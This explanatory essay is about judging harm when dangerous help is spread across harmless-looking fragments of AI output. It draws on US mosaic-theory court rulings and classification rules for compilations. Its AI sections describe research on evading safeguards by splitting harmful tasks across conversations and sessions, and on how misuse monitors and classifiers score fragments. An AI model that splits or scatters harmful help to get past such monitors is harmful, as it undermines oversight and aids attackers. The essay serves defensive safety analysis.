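# Judging harm when dangerous content is spread across harmless-looking parts of an AI's output

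## How harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents check their systems' output for text that would help someone injure people, defraud them or break into their computers. They usually judge each piece of text separately, which works less well when outputs are long. A model can write an answer of many pages, reason at length before it answers, and work with the same person over dozens of conversations. Harmful help may be spread so thinly across all this text that no single passage would seem dangerous on its own.

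A fragment is a sentence, reasoning step, answer or whole session that a judge would consider harmless when reading it alone. Aggregate harm is the harm that a set of fragments makes possible together, beyond what each makes possible alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally describes the case where a sequence of requests to an AI agent, q₁ to qₖ, achieves a harmful goal when taken together, but no single request achieves it. The idea is older than AI, and American lawyers call a version of it the mosaic theory.

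Classifiers and graders are both common judges of harm in this field. A classifier is an automatic system that gives text a harm score, often while the model is still writing, so the score may be based on an incomplete answer. A grader, which can be a person or another model, scores the finished output, usually against written criteria. Researchers often use both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which tested safeguards at the AI company Anthropic. Classifiers guarded the model, and a language model then graded the answers that testers obtained. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A classifier and a grader can disagree about the same output simply because one of them scored more of it.

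### The ship and the sixteen ports

A ship is about to sail to a secret destination. An outsider knows only that it is one of sixteen equally likely ports, so a guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The outsider then obtains four routine supply notes. One is an order for winter clothing, which fits the half of the ports that are cold. The others are an order for plug adaptors, an order for charts of a western coast, and a budget entry for a canal toll, and each of these also fits half of the ports. Each note halves the list left by the others, whatever order they arrive in, so the four together leave only one port.

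| Notes in hand | Ports still possible | Chance of naming the right port | Gain from the latest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6.25% | – |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 6.25 points |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 25 points |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 50 points |

An order for winter coats looks harmless, but it can help someone identify a secret port. Suppose there are 16 equally likely ports, and the order is one of four notes that each independently rule out half of them. Any one note raises the chance of picking the right port from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8, a gain of 6.25 percentage points. A grader who scored the notes separately might add up these gains and get 25 points, but all four notes together identify the port with certainty, a gain of 93.75 points.

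Each note halves the list, but halving a list of two raises the chance of a correct guess much more than halving a list of sixteen. The canal-toll note therefore raises that chance by 6.25 percentage points for a reader with no other notes and by 50 points for a reader who has the other three, even though its wording is the same.

In the table, a judge who waits for certainty will act at the fourth note, but the outsider is already right half the time after the third. Pramod and colleagues account for timing in their test of monitors, where a monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. An alarm at the very first message therefore counts as a miss, as does one after the goal is complete.

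### The number in two shares

The second example starts from the same odds. The secret is a whole number from 0 to 15. The first share is a number drawn at random from the same range. The second share is the secret minus the first share, with 16 added if the result is below zero. Suppose the secret is 11 and the first share is 14. Then 11 − 14 = −3, and adding 16 makes the second share 13. Anyone who has both shares can add them to get 27, then subtract 16 to recover the secret, 11.

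The first share reveals nothing about the secret because it was drawn without reference to it. The second share also reveals nothing on its own. Whatever the secret is, each of the sixteen possible second shares results from exactly one draw, and all the draws are equally likely. Someone who has only the second share, 13, therefore still has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the secret, the same as someone who has neither share. Cryptographers call this technique secret sharing.

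Each supply note carries a little information, and the notes reveal more when someone combines them. A sufficiently sensitive grader could flag all four, but would also flag every order for coats. The two shares reveal the whole secret together but nothing individually, so a flawless grader who examined each one alone would correctly score both at zero. Making that grader more sensitive would not help, because the secret exists only in the relation between the two numbers.

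Both examples meet the formal condition that the whole achieves the goal and no part does, so that condition doesn't determine how much warning the parts give. Most real chatbot output is probably closer to the supply notes, since a paragraph of ordinary explanation has a meaning of its own and an expert can often see what it might belong to. The shares show the limit of judging parts one at a time, however well it is done.

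### Spread-out content and coded content

Suppose a fifth note turns up with the name of the port written in cipher. It looks like gibberish, but a reader who decodes it has the whole secret and doesn't need the other four notes. This is coded content, in which a single passage is harmful once decoded. In spread-out content, each passage is harmless on its own, even when fully understood.

When Cunningham and colleagues looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier classifiers, they distinguished attempts that scattered harmful material over many segments of a longer text from attempts that disguised the model's answer. The scattered material was in the user's request, so this problem is related to that of fragments in an output but not identical to it. Judging disguised content requires a better reading of one passage, whereas judging scattered content requires seeing more passages. The two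 problems sometimes overlap. Some of the disguised answers made no sense without the request that had produced them, so a judge who saw only the answer was in much the same position as someone holding one share of a split secret.

### Four places where fragments can lie

The simplest case is a single long answer, which a grader can in principle read from end to end. Even there, the harmful content can be diluted by the harmless text around it. *AprielGuard* (2025), which evaluates a content-moderation model, points to risks that emerge only over a long document or conversation and do not show in short excerpts. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) argues that checking a long text sentence by sentence is expensive and overlooks how harmful content interacts with its surroundings. That study covered toxic and hateful language in models' input, so it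 applies to their output only by analogy.

Fragments can also appear in a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working toward its final answer. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, labeled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by the role each played. A remark that an activity is illegal received one label if the model then refused, and a different, harmful label if it went on to help. This is good evidence that context changes what a sentence does. It is weaker evidence that harmless sentences add up to a harmful whole, because the team chose traces that earlier annotators had already marked as wholly or partly harmful, and about 69% of the sentences received a harmful label.

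In a conversation, the fragments are spread over several replies, each answering a question that looks reasonable. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares stating a harmful aim in a single request with having a simulated user build toward the same aim over many turns. All three assistants tested produced more harmful material over many turns. A safety score based on single requests can therefore make a model look safer than it is. The provider does, however, have the whole conversation in one log.

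When a task is split across separate sessions, the model typically starts each one with no memory of the last, while the person remembers everything and keeps the results. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured the effect of this by giving nine models the same subtasks in one request, in one conversation or in separate sessions. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% for one request, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. A run counted as a success if the collected results met at least half of the items on a checklist. At least two of the nine models showed no meaningful rise. Where splitting the task does help, only the user has the finished whole, and a provider who wants to judge it has to reassemble it first.

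The supply notes could turn up in any of these places. Four notes in one folder are easy to read together, but if four clerks in different offices each hold one, the notes can still reveal the port even when every clerk is careful and competent.

### Uplift and the baseline

Whether the parts add up to harm depends on how much more they let a person do toward a harmful end than that person could already do with other sources, such as a web search or a weaker model. This difference is called uplift, and what the person could already do is called the baseline.

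The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND applies the term to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute applies it to the help that bad actors get with real harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, applies it to changes in performance from one model version to the next. The relevant sense for judging fragments comes from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which defines uplift as the added ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. This definition focuses on what a model's user can now do, which is what determines aggregate harm, rather than on whether the model ever emits dangerous content.

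Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with the AI divided by that of people without it. The people without it must still have search engines and documentation, or the baseline will be artificially low and the AI will look more dangerous than it is. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) instead define misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the help of a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly.

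The verdict on a fragment depends on whether uplift is calculated by division or subtraction. Every supply note has an uplift of 2 as a ratio, whether it comes first or last, but as a difference the first note adds 6.25 points and the last adds 50. A grader who reports that a note "doubled the reader's chances" and one who reports "about six points" may be describing the same order for coats. With the shares, even the ratio depends on what the reader already has. One share gives a ratio of exactly 1, or no uplift, to someone with neither share, and a ratio of 16 to someone who already has the other.

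Arguments about real cases also tend to be about the baseline. On 1 January 2025, a soldier shot himself in a rented truck that exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police said he had earlier asked ChatGPT questions, which ranged from explosive targets to whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to the Associated Press report *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI told CBS News that the chatbot had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings (*Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*).

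Public availability lowers uplift but doesn't necessarily bring it to zero, because a tool that finds and sorts scattered public facts saves its user that work. Only a comparison with people using ordinary search could show how much this helps. Many safety tests cannot make that comparison because their tasks are too easy. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and unguarded, freely downloadable models were enough to solve most of them. When they looked for questions that weak models got wrong, guarded models refused and strong unguarded models could answer, only 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates qualified, plus some on cybersecurity. Such a baseline also goes out of date, because the same output from a guarded model gives less uplift as freely available models improve.

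### Dual-use information

Most fragments are dual-use information, which people can use for good or for harm. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for making models unlearn selected knowledge, defines a dual-use concept as one that is not harmful in itself and becomes beneficial or harmful depending on context. An order for winter coats roughly fits this definition, because it keeps a crew warm and an outsider can learn something about the port from it.

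That definition describes a kind of knowledge but not when a grader should object to it. Under a grading rubric in *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for models that people use to look things up, a response passes if it stays at a conceptual or defensive level and a bad actor would still have to supply all the key steps. It fails if it brings a harmful actor measurably closer to the goal, even if the help is incomplete.

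This rule is strict, and arguably too strict for the supply notes. Each note raises the outsider's chance of being right from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8, which is measurably closer, so all four fail, as would a great many innocent orders for coats and adaptors. Yet the same rule passes both shares of the secret number if the grader looks at them separately, because either share alone brings a reader no closer to the secret.

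## Court rulings on withholding harmless items that reveal a secret together

Since the 1970s, American courts have had to decide when an official may withhold a harmless record because of what it might reveal when combined with others. Most of these cases fall under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The law has nine exemptions, which protect secrets such as the identity of an informant. An agency that relies on an exemption must justify it in court, where the judge considers the matter afresh. Under the mosaic theory, an agency may also withhold a record that contains no secret if it would help someone work one out.

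According to *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010), hardly anyone disputes that harmless facts can reveal a secret together. The theory becomes controversial when governments use it to justify withholding records, silencing people or collecting information about them.

### Intercepted messages and unnamed universities

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, to an agreement to show the agency his writings about it before publishing them. The CIA could block only classified material that it had not already disclosed officially, but the judges declined to check whether the classification was justified. In a passage that later judges repeatedly quoted, they reasoned that the significance of one item may depend on knowledge of many others, so a fact that seems trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to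 someone with a broad view. They added that courts are badly placed to acquire that view in foreign intelligence. Later courts usually adopted both points.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), 27 people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, had intercepted their international messages without warrants. They wanted the government to disclose a harmless item for each of them, a yes or no on whether the NSA had acquired any of their messages.

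The government argued that even this would reveal how the NSA worked. The plaintiffs knew which channels their own messages had used, and so did the people abroad who had written to them. Suppose a foreign group had telephoned some of the plaintiffs and sent telegrams to the others. If the NSA confirmed that it had messages only for those who received telegrams, the group could infer that the agency was reading its telegrams and probably missing its calls. Together, the answers could show which channels the agency watched, even though any single answer would show very little.

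The court asked only whether there was a "reasonable danger" that answering would expose military secrets, and it gave the government's view the "utmost deference". The judges read sworn statements that the plaintiffs' lawyers never saw. They upheld the secrecy claim in full, which left the plaintiffs unable to prove the central fact of their case.

The plaintiffs had tried a mosaic argument of their own. Other agencies had given the NSA watchlists with the names of about 1,200 Americans, and the NSA had produced about 2,000 reports. The plaintiffs argued that if a person's name was on a list, the court should presume that the NSA had intercepted that person's messages. The court refused, because a report might come from a message that merely mentioned the person. It wanted to know "with some certainty" that being on a list made interception reasonably likely. That was sensible, but the court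 had not pressed the government nearly as hard about its inference, which was the same kind of argument from scattered facts. There may be good reasons to ask more of someone who alleges wrongdoing than of someone who warns of a danger.

Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that his colleagues had ignored how much was already public. A Senate committee had described the telegram program at length, and in another lawsuit the government had admitted that the NSA acquired six of the plaintiff's messages. The trial judge had heard the secret testimony and still saw no reasonable danger in confirming that the agency had someone's telegrams. Bazelon was in effect arguing that confirming or denying this reveals less to someone who already knows most of the story.

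In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions because they could reveal the identities of individual researchers. Between 1953 and 1966, the CIA had financed MKULTRA, a program of research on controlling human behavior that involved at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. When two people asked for the names, the agency identified the 59 institutions that had consented but withheld the other 21 and all the researchers. A 1947 law made the CIA's director responsible for protecting intelligence sources, and the Court held that the researchers were sources. Although the institutions' names were not themselves sources, an observer who knew about the project and learned where the work took place could often deduce who had done it. The Court found the director's judgment on this point reasonable.

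Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought the Court had defined "source" far too broadly. He accepted that an agency may withhold facts that lead to a protected person. But the majority's definition covered anyone who provided information related to the CIA's intelligence work, even people with no interest in confidentiality. The majority's own example was a subscription to an obscure but public East European technical journal, from which an adversary could learn what interested the agency. Marshall called the protected class "boundless". His objection matters for any mosaic claim, because a broader secret makes more fragments suspicious. If the secret is one ship's destination, an order for coats has some bearing on it and an order for office paper has none, but both are relevant if the secret is everything the navy takes an interest in.

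### The list of detainees

The D.C. Circuit considered a much larger mosaic in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government detained over 700 people on immigration charges, 134 on federal criminal charges, and an undisclosed number as material witnesses, whom a judge allows the government to hold to secure their testimony. Public interest groups asked for the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, and the dates and places of arrest, detention and release. The government withheld most of this information under an exemption for law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere" with enforcement proceedings.

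The trial judge ordered the government to release the names, ruling that this exemption required assessing each disclosure separately. The appeals court reversed the order by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that a single name might look trivial, but a full list would give al-Qaeda "a composite picture" of the investigation. The group would generally know where its members had been that September, so it could compare the list with that knowledge to see where investigators had concentrated and which members they had missed. The court also let the government withhold the lawyers' names, because reporters could call the lawyers and rebuild the list of clients.

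The plaintiffs replied that terrorist groups probably already knew who had been arrested, and that officials had themselves announced several names. The majority said it could not assess what the groups knew, and that an official list would confirm their suspicions even if they had guessed correctly. It added that a few announcements did not make the complete list harmless. This last point seems right. If a newspaper has already printed two of the supply notes, that is no reason to publish the other two, and it may be a reason to take extra care with them.

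Judge David Tatel dissented, and his questions are more useful to a grader than anything in the majority opinion. He had no doubt that some of the information was properly secret. But the government had treated every detainee and every kind of fact alike, although its own official conceded that some detainees might turn out to have no useful information. Tatel asked how the names of people unknown to al-Qaeda would help it map the investigation, and why release dates should be withheld when the official's statement contained no justification for doing so. He wanted an official to give any good answers under oath, and he thought the majority was supplying them on the government's behalf.

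Tatel also noted that a mosaic with missing pieces can mislead. If the government had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, a list of detainees would point to the wrong city. The supply notes in the ship example don't mislead this way, because each one correctly rules out half the ports. Real fragments may make a reader more confident but less accurate. Combining facts can also serve the public. Someone with the arrest and release dates could work out how long the government had held each person, which was directly relevant to the plaintiffs' concern about imprisonment without charge.

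The majority's inference is persuasive for a complete list with dates and places of arrest. It is much weaker for release dates, and weaker still for the names of people with no connection to terrorism. The court could have separated these categories without disputing anyone's expertise on al-Qaeda.

### Closed deportation hearings

Two other appeals courts had already considered a similar argument and reached opposite results. Ten days after the attacks, the chief immigration judge, Michael Creppy, ordered his colleagues to close all hearings in "special interest" cases to the press, the public and the detainees' families. Court staff could not confirm that such a case was on the schedule. Newspapers challenged the order in Michigan and New Jersey.

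The Michigan case concerned the deportation hearings of Rabih Haddad, who had overstayed a tourist visa and ran a charity that the government suspected of funding terrorist groups. In the Sixth Circuit's *Detroit Free Press, et al. v. Ashcroft, et al* (2002), the government submitted statements that "bits and pieces" of testimony, innocuous in isolation, could help terrorists form a bigger picture of its investigation. The court accepted that preventing terrorism was a compelling reason for secrecy, but held that the First Amendment gave the public a right to attend deportation hearings. The government therefore had to tailor any closure narrowly and support it with findings specific enough for another court to check. The order by Chief Immigration Judge Michael Creppy met neither requirement, because it closed a whole class of hearings without requiring findings about any of them.

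In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, decided the same year, the Third Circuit found no such right and let the closures stand. It admitted that the government's sworn predictions were "to some degree speculative", as the D.C. Circuit later recounted with approval, but it would not lightly second-guess security concerns that seemed credible. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes two of the dangers the court saw. Terrorists could use evidence presented at a hearing to change their habits and avoid detection, and they could learn from missing evidence what investigators had not yet discovered.

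Either danger is plausible in a particular case. As a general rule, however, the two together would justify closing any hearing, because both the evidence disclosed and the evidence missing would count as clues. The Sixth Circuit's demand for specific findings guards against this. A judge would have to identify which evidence in the hearing at issue, or which gap in it, would reveal something to an observer.

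The disagreement was never resolved. The Sixth Circuit declined to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. Ashcroft*, and in May 2003 the Supreme Court declined to take up the New Jersey case. Both appeals courts had accepted that harmless testimony might reveal something about an investigation, but they differed over how much the government had to prove before it could act on that possibility.

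### Why judges defer, and what the critics say

Judges who side with the government usually reason that the official knows more of the context than they do. The U.S. Supreme Court said this of the CIA's director in *Sims*, and it follows from the theory. If an item's importance depends on other items, the person who has most of the others is best placed to weigh it. For example, a naval officer with all four supply notes can tell what the canal toll gives away, while a judge who has only the toll can't.

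The same reasoning also protects bad claims. When a judge finds nothing sensitive in a record, the agency can answer that a piece of a mosaic always looks harmless to someone without the rest. The judge's finding then doesn't count against the claim, and it's hard to imagine what would. This is one way to understand the criticism made by David Pozen, who published the first detailed study of the theory in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. Pozen considered the theory "essentially valid", according to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, but argued that agencies and courts had applied it in unfalsifiable ways. Agencies had asserted it more aggressively since 2001, and Pozen wanted judges to examine their claims more closely than precedent required.

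Pozen's other main worry was overbreadth. An order for coats might help someone identify a port, a regiment's next posting or a supplier in financial trouble. An official who doesn't have to say which of these an order might reveal can withhold every order for coats, even though most will have nothing to do with any secret.

In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) studied the submissions that agencies filed to defend the secrecy of classified records. Courts upheld the government's claims 76.2% of the time even when the submissions were substandard, and the quality of the agency's statements had no statistically significant effect on who won. This suggests that a government victory is weak evidence that the withheld items would have revealed a secret together, although the study covered classified records in general and a badly explained secret may still be real.

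Perlin also describes a lawsuit over records that the *Washington Post* requested from the Defense Department in 1981 about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran. The dispute grew to cover 2,000 documents. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed special master reviewed a sample of the withheld records and questioned some of the decisions. The department looked again and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report.

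An agency's explanation of why a record is sensitive can itself reveal the secret, a problem the Supreme Court raised in *Sims*. Tatel's answer was that an official can explain under oath to the judge alone. That puts the other side at a disadvantage, as the plaintiffs in *Halkin* found, but it requires someone outside the agency to follow the reasoning from the record to the harm.

### Operation Mosaic and the FBI's search slips

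In Operation Mosaic, the FBI ran what it called a test of whether people can reassemble a secret from released records. Senior Circuit Judge Williams recounted in a 2019 appeals opinion that William Webster, then the FBI's director, had described the operation in a 1982 article about seemingly innocuous information that agencies had released under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department of Justice, in its summary of *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), dates the operation to the mid-to-late 1970s and calls it a "research and public relations effort".

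That combination calls for caution, since an agency that must answer requests for its records has an interest in showing that releasing them is dangerous. The FBI took the theory seriously enough to run Operation Mosaic, but for the test to count as evidence of how often the theory holds, one would want to know what the readers had to work out, how often they were right, and how often people without the released records were right too.

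The 2018 ruling, on a request for the operation's own records, contains a small mosaic claim. The FBI had removed certain file numbers relating to its agents and support staff. It acknowledged that the numbers might reveal nothing personal by themselves, but said someone could cross-reference them with public information to learn about a person's employment, the region involved and the type of work. The court accepted this explanation, in which the FBI had specified both what a reader would combine and what they would learn.

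*Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017) concerned search slips, which FBI staff routinely create to document their search for files when someone requests records. The law sometimes allows the FBI to tell a requester that no file exists when one does. The Department of Justice's summary of the ruling explains that this created a problem when someone later asked for the slip. Releasing it would probably reveal the file, and openly refusing to release it would alert the requester that a file existed.

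After the court refused to let the FBI withhold all its search slips, the FBI sought to withhold only a limited set. These slips concerned one of its domestic terrorism priorities, about which it had received a "staggering number" of requests naming many people and groups. Someone who collected the slips could learn which investigations existed and which did not, and from that infer the scope and focus of the whole program. The court accepted the narrower claim, but the FBI's legal burden was light, since it only had to show logically how releasing the slips might create a risk that someone would get around the law.

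As in the New Jersey case, silence could reveal as much as an answer, but here the FBI had identified the requests that fitted together and the program they would expose. The court considered other records in the dispute separately. It postponed a decision on some file numbers because it could not tell whether the investigations were open, recently closed or decades old. For the time being, it rejected the FBI's statements about intelligence sources as too broad and conclusory. The requesters won outright on records about a closed murder investigation.

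### What someone who calls a harmless item harmful has to show

The courts applied different standards in these decisions. The government must show far more to overcome a constitutional right to attend a hearing than it did to invoke the state secrets privilege in *Halkin*. But even the deferential courts expected the government to name the larger secret and give some explanation of how the item would lead a reader to it. These explanations were sometimes thin, as Tatel complained, and the dissents are mostly about how detailed they should have been.

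The same two requirements work for a grader of AI output. A grader who writes "This order for coats rules out the eight warm ports" has named a secret and a step toward it, and another grader can check whether the step is sound. The claim "This order could be useful to an enemy" can't be checked and applies to almost anything. Tatel's dissent adds that each kind of item needs its own account, so showing that the canal toll matters shows nothing about the plug adaptors. Bazelon's objection means the account should also cover what the reader already knew.

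Perlin would go further and require agencies to state the probability that a disclosure would damage national security. Officials would find that difficult, as would a grader of real chatbot output. They would also have to specify which reader the probability applies to, because the canal toll helps a reader who has the other three notes far more than a reader who has none.

Graders also have less claim to deference than intelligence officials do. If all the fragments are in one long answer, anyone who reviews the grade can read the same text, so the grader can't claim to see more than the reviewer does. The explanation normally goes to the company that runs the model, so it is less likely to reveal the secret to an adversary. A grader who thinks a harmless paragraph is part of something dangerous can therefore point to the other paragraphs. This is harder when the fragments are spread across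 separate sessions, because a reviewer who sees only one session is in much the same position as the judge with the canal toll. In that case, whoever has the full record should have to produce the other fragments.

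## Classification rules for collections of unclassified facts

Judges usually see a mosaic claim after an official has refused to release something. Officials need a rule much earlier, because they have to decide whether a document is secret when they write it. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) contains the main American rules on who may classify national security information and on what grounds. Section 1.7(e) covers compilations, which are collections of existing items of information.

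### A relationship that no item reveals

Under section 1.7(e), an official may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship". That relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

The standards are fairly demanding on paper. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified. An official classifying the four supply notes as a set has to explain that together they point to one port, that the port is a military secret, and what would happen if an enemy learned it. If one of the notes already names the port, the official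 should classify that note instead.

This test is a little hard to apply to the supply notes, because each one reveals part of the answer and the order doesn't specify how much an item may reveal before it counts as revealing the relationship. The two shares of a secret number clearly meet the test, since neither share reveals anything on its own.

Most employees can't apply the test on their own authority. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), which implements the order, requires them to rely on guidance from an official authorized to classify information for the first time. If a compilation reveals something the guidance doesn't cover, they must refer it to such an official. The Code's older marking rules, *Identification and Markings*, also required a more detailed explanation when someone classified a compilation, since a reader can't see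 the reason from the contents.

The order is still in force. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, wrote in August 2026 that the order defines the rules (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, ISOO, 2026). The notices ISOO (2026) published up to 4 November announced no replacement. ISOO's March guidance on AI (2026) covers the conditions under which agencies may put classified material into AI systems, but it has no rule for an AI system that assembles a secret from unclassified material.

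### Why a secret needs at least one secret part

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at a Department of Energy site in Oak Ridge, thought officials should rarely need to classify a compilation as such. His *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) starts from the department's keystone principle, which forbids dividing classified information so that all its components, including their context, are unclassified. Quist compared the information to a photograph cut into jigsaw pieces. If the whole picture is secret, officials must keep at least one key piece secret so that nobody can rebuild the picture from the rest.

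Quist also concluded from this that a compilation should be unclassified if all its components, including the context, are unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. If such a compilation reveals a secret, someone made a mistake earlier by not classifying one of the pieces. Marking the compilation "Secret" wouldn't help much, because an adversary could still get the pieces and put them together.

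*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) shows how an agency can mistakenly leave the parts of a sensitive collection unclassified, and how it can fix the problem. A reporter had asked for ratings of all 168 major combat units, and an Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, noting that different people could each ask for one unit's ratings. The appeals court reversed the order. Relying on sworn statements from generals, it accepted that the full set was more sensitive than its parts. But immediately after first refusing the request, the Army had also changed its regulation to classify the ratings of single units, so it no longer had to depend on the argument that combining them made them sensitive.

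Quist distinguished a compilation from an association, in which a harmless fact becomes secret because of what it is connected to. Some technical data might be harmless until a reader learns which secret program uses them, so officials should protect anything that shows the link. The ship example also depends on a link, because the four purchase notes, including the order for winter coats, help an outsider find the port only if the outsider knows which ship they are for.

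Section 1.7(e) also refers to an "association or relationship", so the order is closer to Quist's position than it first appears. But the order lets an official classify a collection while leaving every item in it unclassified, which Quist thought was futile if the items were freely available.

The Department of Energy's current rules for nuclear information, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), keep the distinction between associations and compilations but are less strict than Quist about compilations. An association is two or more facts that make a classified statement when combined in a specific way. A compilation is a large number of often similar pieces of information whose selection, arrangement or completeness may add enough value to justify classifying the whole.

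The department also marks associations and compilations differently. If officials label the portions of a document separately, every portion that belongs to an association takes the association's classification. They label a compilation only as a whole. A grader of AI output could do the same. It makes sense to flag both paragraphs when two together state something dangerous, because removing either one leaves the statement incomplete. But if three hundred paragraphs add up to something dangerous, flagging each of them would mislead anyone who later read the labels.

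Quist suspected that labeling each portion of a document separately had led the Defense Department to favor classifying compilations. Officials who judge paragraphs one at a time can miss the connections between them, and then need a theory of compilations to correct the result. Quist admitted that this was an oversimplification, but it plausibly explains how a careful office could run into this problem. A company that scores its chatbot's answers one sentence at a time could have the same problem.

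The jigsaw comparison makes the remedy look easier than it often is. Suppose the navy classifies one of the four supply notes, and an outsider with the other three can still name the right port half the time. The number of additional notes the navy should classify depends on how accurate a guess it can tolerate.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear program, addressed a similar problem in a 1959 bulletin that Quist quotes. One shipping record might show only a trivial quantity, while many records together revealed a significant total. The Commission wanted officials to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. This is right in principle, but someone still has to decide how many records are enough. Quist mentions a puzzle from an earlier article in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all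 500 are secret. The article left open whether 23 locations would be secret, or 498, or 499. The keystone principle would rule out this arrangement, since an adversary could collect the locations one at a time.

### Adding up zeros

Quist also used arithmetic to argue that disclosing a collection of unclassified items causes no damage. The three American classification levels correspond to increasing damage from disclosure. Suppose one Confidential item would cause 1 unit of damage, one Secret item 100 and one Top Secret item 10,000. An unclassified item would cause none, by definition, so the total for any number of them is zero.

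Adding up the damage from each item works only if that damage doesn't depend on which other items the reader has, and in a mosaic it does. For example, each of the two shares of the secret number reveals nothing alone, but together they reveal the whole number.

The keystone principle implies that an official should have protected one of the shares. Quist wanted officials to assume that any reader is an expert who knows all the related unclassified information. Once one share is public, that reader needs only the other to recover the secret, so releasing the second share would be highly damaging and officials should protect it.

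Withholding that one share protects the secret completely, whereas withholding one supply note did not. But on this reply, nobody can give each share a fixed score of zero and add the scores, because a share reveals nothing while the other is withheld and the whole secret once the other is out. The principle also doesn't determine which share to protect. The shares are interchangeable, so in practice the official would have to protect whichever one had not yet been released.

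In a footnote, Quist identified a different weakness. An official who must balance risks against benefits may leave an item unclassified even though it carries some risk. The risks of many such items can add up while their benefits overlap. Suppose the navy considers publishing ten supply notes, each with a risk of 1. Any one of them would let the public check that the navy pays fair prices, a benefit of 3, so an official who considers each note alone would approve it. Publishing all ten still brings a benefit of only 3, but the risk is 10.

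Quist thought the other arguments for the rule still held despite this objection. For AI output, though, the footnote may be more useful than the argument it qualifies. A company that lets its chatbot explain some piece of chemistry has usually accepted a small risk in order to help students. Even if forty such decisions are each reasonable, they don't show that the forty explanations are acceptable together.

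Quist was willing to add up the harm from separate items when they were already classified. In theory, 100 different Confidential items could do as much harm as one Secret item, so a document containing all of them should be Secret. The items had to be really different, because 100 passwords to the same computer are hardly more damaging than one.

Quist nevertheless advised against adopting this rule. Someone cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then know something Secret. The security office would have to decide whether to request a higher clearance for that person or penalize whoever had supplied the second report. To avoid such cases, it would have to keep count of what everyone had read, which was impractical with paper reports in 1991. A company that logs each user's conversations could try this, with some loss of privacy,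 but the count would miss anything the user had read elsewhere.

### What an expert compiler adds

Quist's rule covers compilations to which the compiler has added no "substantive value". Examples include a table of distances between towns, taken from road maps, and a map of land ownership, taken from public records, either of which a clerk could make. Alphabetizing a list of residents makes it easier to use but adds no information about them.

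An expert who edits a technical handbook chooses the reliable figures from a larger number of published ones, and one who writes a review article explains which findings to doubt. These judgments are new information. Officials can classify a judgment if it is secret in itself or if combining it with the older material reveals a secret.

The boundary is less firm than Quist suggested. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), someone requested a list of the titles of policy memoranda written for the president. Many of the titles were unclassified, but the list gave them in chronological order, with dates. Officials argued that a foreign analyst could learn from it what worried the government and how it reacted to events. The court let them withhold the whole list, but left open the possibility of a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Quist treated the dates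 as substantive value, which seems right given their effect on a reader, but a clerk could have sorted the titles by date without understanding any of them.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best-known case about an expert assembler. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb by freelance writer Howard Morland. The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public and that any diligent person could find it. The government argued that much of the material was not public, and that it could restrict even public information if someone combined it in a way that would cause grave harm.

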